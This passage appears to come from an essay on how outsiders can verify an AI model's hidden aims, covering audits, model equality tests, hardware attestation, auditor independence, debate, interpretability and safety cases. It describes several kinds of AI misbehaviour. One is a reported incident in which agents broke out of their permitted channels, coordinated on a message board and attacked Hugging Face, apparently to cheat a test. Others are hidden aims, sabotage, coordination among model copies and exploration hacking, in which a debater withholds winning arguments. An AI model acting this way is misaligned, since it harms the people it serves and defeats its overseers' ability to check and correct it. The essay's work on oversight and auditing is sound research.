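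These levels mostly describe how hard it would be for the company to deceive the auditor, not how hard it would be for B to deceive them both. A company can be completely open about how it trained B and still not know whether B has a hidden aim. An AAL-3 audit includes extensive interpretability research, but current tools might not find such an aim, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques would remain. An AAL-4 audit might therefore prove that the company trained B exactly as it said and still leave the hospital unsure about B's aims.

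### Checking that the model hasn't changed

An audit doesn't help the hospital if the company replaces B after the auditor leaves. To check for this, an auditor at AAL-2 would compare the statistical signatures of the model it examined with those of the model customers use.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing*. Since an unchanged chatbot can answer the same question in different ways, the tester collects many answers from each source and asks whether they could have come from the same distribution. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two answers from the audited model, and $y$ and $y'$ two answers from the model the hospital is using. If $k$ measures how similar two answers are, for instance by counting the positions at which they match, the difference between the distributions is

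$$\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

This is zero if the two models answer in the same way. Suppose the audited model answers a question "yes" 90% of the time and the hospital's model does so 60% of the time. Let $k$ be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the audited model match 82% of the time, two from the hospital's model 52%, and one from each 58%. The difference is $0.82 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.58 = 0.18$. To check whether chance could explain this value, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the difference is at least as large.

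The test typically detected changes to a model about 77% of the time, using an average of only ten answers per question. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. At 11 of them, the answers came from a different distribution than the answers from Meta's weights. Compressing a model to save memory can also change its answers, so the providers weren't necessarily dishonest. But the result suggests that a hospital shouldn't assume a provider is serving the model it claims to serve.

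A test like this can show that two models differ, but it can't prove that they are the same. If the company sent only 1% of conversations to the different model in the example above, the proportion of "yes" answers would fall from 90% to 89.7%. Detecting that drop reliably from that one question would take roughly 220,000 answers from each source. The test also misses any difference that its questions don't reveal. And if the company can recognise the test questions, it can send them to the audited model and everything else to another.

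### Proof from the hardware

Secure hardware can provide stronger evidence. Some chips have a protected area of memory that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change, and they can report what is running there. This is called attestation. For B, it could work like this:

1. At the end of the audit, the auditor calculates a hash of B's weights and software. A hash is a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if anybody alters even one number.
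2. When the company starts B on its server, the chip calculates the hash of everything it loads into the protected area.
3. The hospital sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number and the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer put inside it.
4. The hospital checks the signature and compares the hash with the auditor's.

The random number prevents the company from sending an old report. The hospital also needs an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. Otherwise the company could use one server to pass the check and another to talk to patients.

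If everything works, the hospital knows that it is talking to exactly the model the auditor examined, even when it asks questions that nobody has tried. But the hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the AI company, which keeps the chip in its own building, may be able to tamper with it. An AAL-4 audit would therefore include taking some chips apart. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out secure hardware for evaluations, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

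A company can also use cryptography to prove that an answer came from a model with a particular hash, without revealing the weights or relying on a special chip. Generating the proof takes much more computation than generating the answer.

Neither method provides evidence that B behaves well. If B secretly favors the company's painkillers, a chip will still attest to the model, and a cryptographic proof will still confirm that the server calculated the biased recommendation correctly. These methods make an audit's results last longer, so their value is limited by the value of the audit.

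### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In refereed learning, the second prover benefits from exposing the first one's mistakes, but an auditor that the company chooses and pays may lose its next contract if it exposes the company's mistakes.

The best evidence that this matters comes from pollution audits. The Indian state of Gujarat required some industrial plants to have an auditor measure their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers randomly moved 233 plants to a new system, in which auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their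 reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

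This is strong evidence that a client's control over its auditor can ruin an audit, even when the auditor only has to read an instrument. The same remedy may not work for every claim about AI. Technicians can catch a dishonest pollution auditor by measuring the same chimney again, and physicians can catch a dishonest AI auditor by scoring the same conversations again. But nobody can simply measure B's hidden aims again, so it would be hard to reward auditors for being right about them.

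Brundage and colleagues would require AAL-2 auditors to have more than one source of income and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, auditors would have to be paid by someone other than the company they audit. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires annual audits of very large online platforms, is milder. Cen and Alur note that it bars an auditor from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

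AI companies don't yet follow the stricter rules. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate an AI company from the inside while doing other significant business with it.

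An auditor with a close relationship to a developer can still criticize it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. METR (2026) judged that the AI research section of the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR thought the survey's sample size and question framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. Here the auditor checked an argument, which no test of the model could have done.

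### What outsiders could check after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when many of the agents (copies of the models working on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work.

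The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about \$400,000. They spoke with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

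The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI used a simpler rule to choose nearly 1,200 transcripts for them, including some they already had. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their data wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Auditors can check any evidence a company selects this way if they have a second record to compare it with.

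But the investigators and OpenAI had agreed on only seven questions, which didn't cover how training had produced the behavior, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

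The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and described malicious actions too charitably. They were also copies of one of the models under investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but said they could have missed some.

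OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, but the investigators say they disclose any removal that was important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, though they admit that some of their wording was affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in the future. Refusing payment didn't make them fully independent, because they still depended on OpenAI for access.

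### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. They and other AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving METR this access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly object to.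 Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

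Apollo's assignment is the closest to the hospital's question about hidden aims. Its team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward such behavior, that strong tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't occurred in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

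An auditor could divide the claim about B in the same way. It could search the training data for anything that rewarded sales, try to provoke B into promoting the company's products, check past conversations for signs that B already had, and plan a sale in B's place to see whether the company's monitoring would notice. B could still have a hidden aim after passing all four checks, but that would be less likely. Only an auditor with access to the company's records could do all of this.

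Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish. Apollo can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the teams' members and chooses which employees they may speak to. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) It also points out that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz thinks the chosen evaluators are good and welcomes the project, but he agrees that it provides less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. That seems right. An auditor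 who can speak only to selected employees may still discover a lot, but is less likely to discover something the company wants to hide.

### What the law requires

These arrangements are voluntary, so the companies can change or end them. Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, but only developers with annual revenue above \$500 million must be audited.

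From January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial conflicts and must assess whether the developer substantially complies with the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. Penalties can reach \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. The law still lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. The audit covers the developer's compliance and internal controls, so it may reveal little about a model's aims.

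California has decided to regulate AI auditors but not to require anyone to hire them. Since January 2026, large developers there have had to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Two other laws, signed in September 2026, cover audits of the controls companies need to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who sells these audits must register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. They can also apply for an official credential, and an audit may reduce a developer's legal liability. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines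 about a year earlier.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the developer's documents aren't enough to establish compliance, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Because these experts don't depend on the developer for fees or access, the Commission could challenge the developer's claims much more effectively than a hired auditor. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the law doesn't require the Commission to audit every model.

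The company that sells B may be too small for the Illinois law to cover, and the Commission is unlikely to investigate a chatbot for one hospital. But the hospital can refuse to buy B without an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules, especially in health care. A group of hospitals could do the same, choosing the auditor and paying the fee itself.

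## How would an honest opponent know what a model hides?

Suppose the hospitals also hire an opponent and promise it a large reward if it shows that assistant B secretly promotes the company's products. The reward gives the opponent a reason to look for a hidden aim, but the opponent may still have no way to find out whether B has one.

All adversarial checking requires that when someone makes a false claim, another party knows it is false, wants to say so, and can show it to a verifier who knows less. A physician can often do all this in a dispute about a drug dose. In a dispute about B's aims, an opponent may want to expose a false claim but not know enough to do so.

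### What rivals reveal about each other

Economists have asked when a decision-maker can rely on people who want to influence the decision. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who provide verifiable information. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise one result from that paper: the parties together reveal all their information if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known.

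A sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition. If the hospital knows which tests the company ran and what the company would like to hide, it can assume that any missing results are bad. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition isn't generally enough for a decision-maker who lacks this knowledge, but that it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

The hospital knows little about B's aims, so it would have to rely on that opposition. But rivals may reveal less than partners would. In an example by Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any patient. Each company can publish a test that shows which patients its drug suits. Half the patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy only a drug that is more likely than not to work well.

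| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25% each | 40% for company 1, 20% for company 2 |
| Company 1 publishes | 20% for company 1, 40% for company 2 | 34% each |

The table gives the share of patients who buy each drug. Both companies would do better if both published, but each does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. The problem goes away if each company can also test the other's drug, because each would like to publish its rival's results.

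Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed not to reduce what the parties reveal only if each party could add by itself any information they could all provide together. The makers of A and B don't meet this condition. Either can send questions to the other's assistant, but only B's maker can inspect B's weights. An honest rival therefore needs more access to B, as well as a reason to criticize it.

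Publishing evidence also costs money. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies parties who can't lie but can stay silent, and who may have no evidence. Suppose an investigator has evidence that would raise the hospital's suspicion of B to 40%, while silence would leave it at 30%. If the cost of publishing is worth nine points of suspicion to the investigator, it will publish, because it gains ten. Now suppose there is a second investigator. If the first stays silent, it expects the second's evidence to move the hospital towards the truth on average, say from 30% to 33%. The first now stays silent, because publishing would gain it only seven points.

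This can happen even if the second investigator wants the hospital to trust B. An extra opponent can therefore leave the hospital worse informed. If hiding evidence costs more than publishing it, each new party instead makes the others disclose more. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined \$70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A hospital could write a similar penalty into its contract with the company.

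### Where the knowledge could come from

Canetti and colleagues allow the provers in refereed learning to have more computing power than the verifier, better access to the ground truth, or more knowledge of the models. Nobody has a list of B's true aims, so the opponent would have to work them out.

With unlimited computing power, an honest opponent could run B on every possible conversation, then again with a rival manufacturer's name in place of the company's. Comparing the answers would show whether B favors the company's products. But a message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take $10^{400}$ forms, and in the worst case such searches cannot avoid an exponential amount of computation.

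Training records might be more useful. If they show that the company rewarded B for sales, the opponent has evidence that any judge can understand. But the company keeps these records and may alter them. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a way to produce a training record that becomes invalid if somebody modifies it, even if the trainer and the party presenting the proof collude. A verifier can check the record with little work, trusting some short hashing steps instead of the whole training run. Still, B could have learned to favor the company without anyone rewarding it for sales. The opponent would then have to recognise the cause somewhere in a genuine record of billions of words.

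Debate often uses a copy of the model as the opponent. The copy has the same weights as B but may not be able to report what they do. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites research showing that a language model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached that answer. An honest copy could therefore give the wrong reason for recommending a painkiller. And if B has a hidden aim, the copy has the same aim and may hide it too.

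The opponent could also question B for months. Suppose it finds that B recommends the company's painkiller to 80 out of 100 patients, but a rival's identical product to only 30. The hospital can repeat this experiment without knowing how the opponent thought of it. But the opponent may never ask the right questions. In AuditBench, even the most successful investigator missed the planted behavior in 42% of its attempts.

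Interpretability could help an opponent that doesn't know what to ask. If a feature representing the company's products became active in unexpected places, the opponent would have something to test. However, the white-box tools in AuditBench helped little with the models that were hardest to investigate, so an honest opponent with full access to B might still not know what B hides.

### When both sides miss the problem

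If no opponent objects, the hospital has to decide how much the silence is worth. At AuditBench's best success rate, one clean result would lower a 10% chance that B has a hidden aim to about 4.5%, assuming no false alarms. If a second opponent misses hidden aims equally often but for unrelated reasons, both would miss one only $0.42^2 \approx 18\%$ of the time, and the chance after two clean results is

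$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.18}{0.10 \times 0.18 + 0.90} \approx 2\%.$$

If the second opponent always misses what the first one misses, the chance stays at 4.5%. Two copies of the same model, or two teams with the same tools, are probably closer to this case.

The two sides may also gain from the same falsehood. Suppose assistants A and B each favor their own maker's products. A's maker would like to embarrass B's maker, but a public scandal about hidden advertising would lead hospitals to examine A too. The companies compete over which assistant is better, but both want hospitals to trust such assistants. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that parties who speak in turn may all stay quiet because each expects that revealing something would provoke further revelations.

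*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) considers parties who can lie at a cost that depends on the size of the lie. Its main result is that consulting parties with opposed interests in public, one after the other, is the only arrangement that is efficient, robust to collusion and minimal. This is a good reason to make the companies answer each other openly. But the result assumes opposed interests, so the hospital would need an opponent that sells no assistant of its own.

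### Doing without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) are particularly concerned that debate needs one of the two models to be truthful. They also think it may be unrealistic to assume the models are equally capable. Their protocols use a single prover, which may be dishonest.

The prover runs a long computation that relies on many human judgments, and the verifier checks a few of them itself. If the computation is robust enough to tolerate a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of wrong judgments, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than that fraction to change the result. The most efficient protocol for robust computations assumes that the prover has limited computing power. In this protocol the verifier checks on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ judgments, which is about 100 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations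 robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

The company could use such a protocol to prove that physicians would approve of B's product recommendations in a huge set of test conversations. But the hospital would first have to know that a hidden aim would show up in those conversations, and the protocol can't establish that.

Zhang and colleagues also use a single prover and call their goal "verifiability without transparency". A person asks a language model for details of its argument, checks them, and accepts the claim once enough checks pass. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers.

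For example, a person can check the product of two large tables of numbers without recalculating it. They multiply both sides by the same random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, which differ at least half the time if the product is wrong. If the person makes no mistakes, a wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such checks. More checks would lower that chance but give a tired person more opportunities to reject a correct product by mistake.

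Nobody knows of a check like this for hidden aims. The hospital can pick questions at random, but it can't say how likely a random question is to expose an aim that B was hiding, so it needs somebody who knows where to look.

### Letting the debaters inspect each other

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a way to combine debate with interpretability. A model debates a copy of itself in front of a human judge. Each debater can question earlier versions of the other and use interpretability tools to inspect the other's internals. A debater can win by showing the judge evidence that the other is deceptive or dangerous.

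This could greatly reduce the judge's work. Bob might examine millions of Alice's activations and report only that a feature for the company's painkillers is active while Alice discusses a skin rash. The judge wouldn't have to understand the rest of the network, but would still need to know that the activations came from the right model, that the feature represents painkillers, and that it affects Alice's advice.

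Cryptography can help show where the evidence came from. *ExpProof* (2025) presents a method that lets a bank, for example, commit to one confidential model and prove to a customer that it calculated an explanation correctly. The bank must use an explanation algorithm chosen beforehand, so it can't try different settings until it gets a flattering result. The proof doesn't show that the algorithm gives good explanations. *ExpProof* quotes a warning that explanations produced after the fact are "highly problematic in an adversarial context".

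The judge could check the other two points by experiment. If the feature represents painkillers, it should activate on new texts about painkillers and stay inactive on most others. If it affects the advice, suppressing it should change what Alice recommends. The judge should also check how often the same evidence appears in models known to be innocent. A debater that wins by finding deception has a reason to report it even where there is none, and Taylor and colleagues' deception probes reacted even to double negatives.

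Hubinger points out that it may be hard to train debaters to detect deception, because they have to learn how to inspect a model, what to look for, and that doing so wins debates. Examples of successful detection seem to require deceptive models, which developers are trying not to create. Researchers now create such models deliberately for auditing games, so this may be less of an obstacle than it was in 2020, but a debater trained on aims that researchers planted may not recognise aims that arise naturally. It is also unclear how to forbid deception while requiring one debater to defend an answer it doesn't believe.

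### Attacking an explanation

If the owner has to explain the model's decisions first, an opponent can try to show that the explanation is misleading, and may not have to discover what the model hides.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents a system with three players. Arthur sorts inputs into classes but sees only a small part of each one, called a feature. Merlin chooses features that help Arthur give the right answer, and Morgana chooses features that might trick him into giving the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know who chose a feature, and he may answer "Don't know".

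Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a secret code. Suppose they sort pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky. Merlin could show Arthur the sea in every picture of a boat and the sky in every picture of an island. Arthur would always be right, although neither feature distinguishes boats from islands. Morgana can exploit the code by showing him the sky from a picture of a boat. To protect himself, Arthur has to answer "Don't know" to both features, and Merlin has to show him the boat.

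A good explanation should use features that really indicate the class. Wäldchen and colleagues measure this by precision: if Merlin shows a feature from one picture, precision is the average probability that another picture with the same feature belongs to the same class. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the largest fraction of either class on which Arthur fails to answer correctly with Merlin's help, and $\epsilon_s$ the largest fraction on which Morgana tricks him. If both classes are equally common, then

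$$\text{precision} \ge 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \epsilon_c + \kappa\epsilon_s/\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success at finding convincing features with Merlin's, and $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the features are spread within the two classes. Suppose $\epsilon_c = 0.05$, $\epsilon_s = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 1$. If Morgana is as good as Merlin ($\alpha = 1$), the precision is at least 94%. If she is a tenth as good, the guaranteed minimum falls to 85%, and if she is a hundredth as good, it falls to 44%, which is worthless because a coin toss would give 50%.

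An auditor can measure $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$, but a low $\epsilon_s$ may mean only that Morgana's algorithm is weak. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that $\alpha$ should be large if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. An auditor checking a company's explanations would therefore need roughly as much computing power as the company used to produce them.

The value of $\kappa$ is harder to establish. Suppose one class has six pictures of a single fruit and one picture of six fish, while the other has six pictures of a single fish and one of six fruits. Each individual fruit or fish appears once in each class, so seeing one doesn't help identify the class. Merlin can still use fruit as a code for the first class and fish for the second, and Morgana can trick Arthur on only one picture in seven. Here $\kappa$ is 6. Wäldchen and colleagues can't currently confirm that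 a real dataset has a small $\kappa$.

They also tested whether Merlin could hide discrimination. Using census data, they trained a classifier to accept only men and penalised Merlin for showing Arthur a person's sex. When Arthur didn't have to resist Morgana, Merlin showed him education for men and working hours for women, a code that let the discrimination continue. When Arthur had to resist her at least 90% of the time, a moderate penalty no longer stopped Merlin from revealing sex. A larger penalty made him hide it, but accuracy then fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped.

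The result is impressive for a small problem, but it depended on removing marital status and family relationship from the data. When these were included, Merlin could use them to signal a person's sex. Similarly, a hospital might see that B bases a recommendation on a patient's postcode without realising that the postcode stands in for income.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends this work to larger problems by using encodings of concepts. The original guarantees cover only classifiers with two classes. B writes free text, and its maker didn't train it to base each decision on a feature that Morgana could attack. Even if the maker had, the guarantee would concern which facts about a patient indicate B's decision, but it wouldn't show why B uses them.

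### Whether the opponent has to look inside

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that developers need to understand their models' internals before the models become much more powerful. One of his reasons was that a deceptive model won't readily reveal its deception in its behavior. He wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Anthropic has since used internal evidence in its system cards, but the auditing games suggest that reliable detection is still far off.

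Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was less hopeful in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published in May 2025. He argued that neither interpretability nor black-box testing was likely to provide highly reliable safeguards, and that interpretability should be one imperfect layer among several. Later that year, his team moved further away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and towards methods that help with specific problems. On this view, an honest opponent should use every available source of knowledge, preferably sources that fail for different reasons.

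Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give debate the central role. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
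2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps this fraction small while the company uses the agent.
4. The remaining mistakes are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses every remaining mistake to do as much damage as possible, and try to keep such mistakes rare. The developer therefore doesn't have to show that the agent has no hidden aim. Suppose a successful act of sabotage takes ten bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run with an error rate of 0.1%. It would take one bad action per run on average, so sabotage would be unlikely unless the mistakes clustered in a few runs. Resetting the agent after each run is meant to stop it from spreading a plan over many runs. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the agent might coordinate without communicating,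 because they are based on the same system.

This approach replaces an internal claim with a rate claim, which is much easier to check. It suits settings where a few mistakes can't do serious harm. That rules out medical assistants, since one bad recommendation could kill a patient before anybody retrained the model.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Those industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment safety cases are often attempts to justify a system that has already been built.

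The debate safety case also depends on good human judgments. Random errors should cancel out over training, but systematic ones won't. In practice a model would imitate the human judges, and that model might collude with the agent. Buhl and colleagues also needed a debate protocol that could handle obfuscated arguments. The prover-estimator debate protocol they were expecting has since appeared, but its guarantee for honest provers still covers only stable arguments. In 2025 they concluded that their overall argument was "not strong with current techniques".

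Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking a major gap. A model hacks exploration when it avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces that strategy. For example, a debater might know that its opponent secretly promotes the company's products and never mention this, even though mentioning it would win the debate. The judge would see two capable debaters and no objection, so a developer needs evidence that the debaters aren't holding back winning arguments. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for exploration hacking, including training one debater further while the other stays fixed, to see whether it starts to win more often. They don't yet know how to get robust evidence, and they strongly expect to need new white-box techniques.
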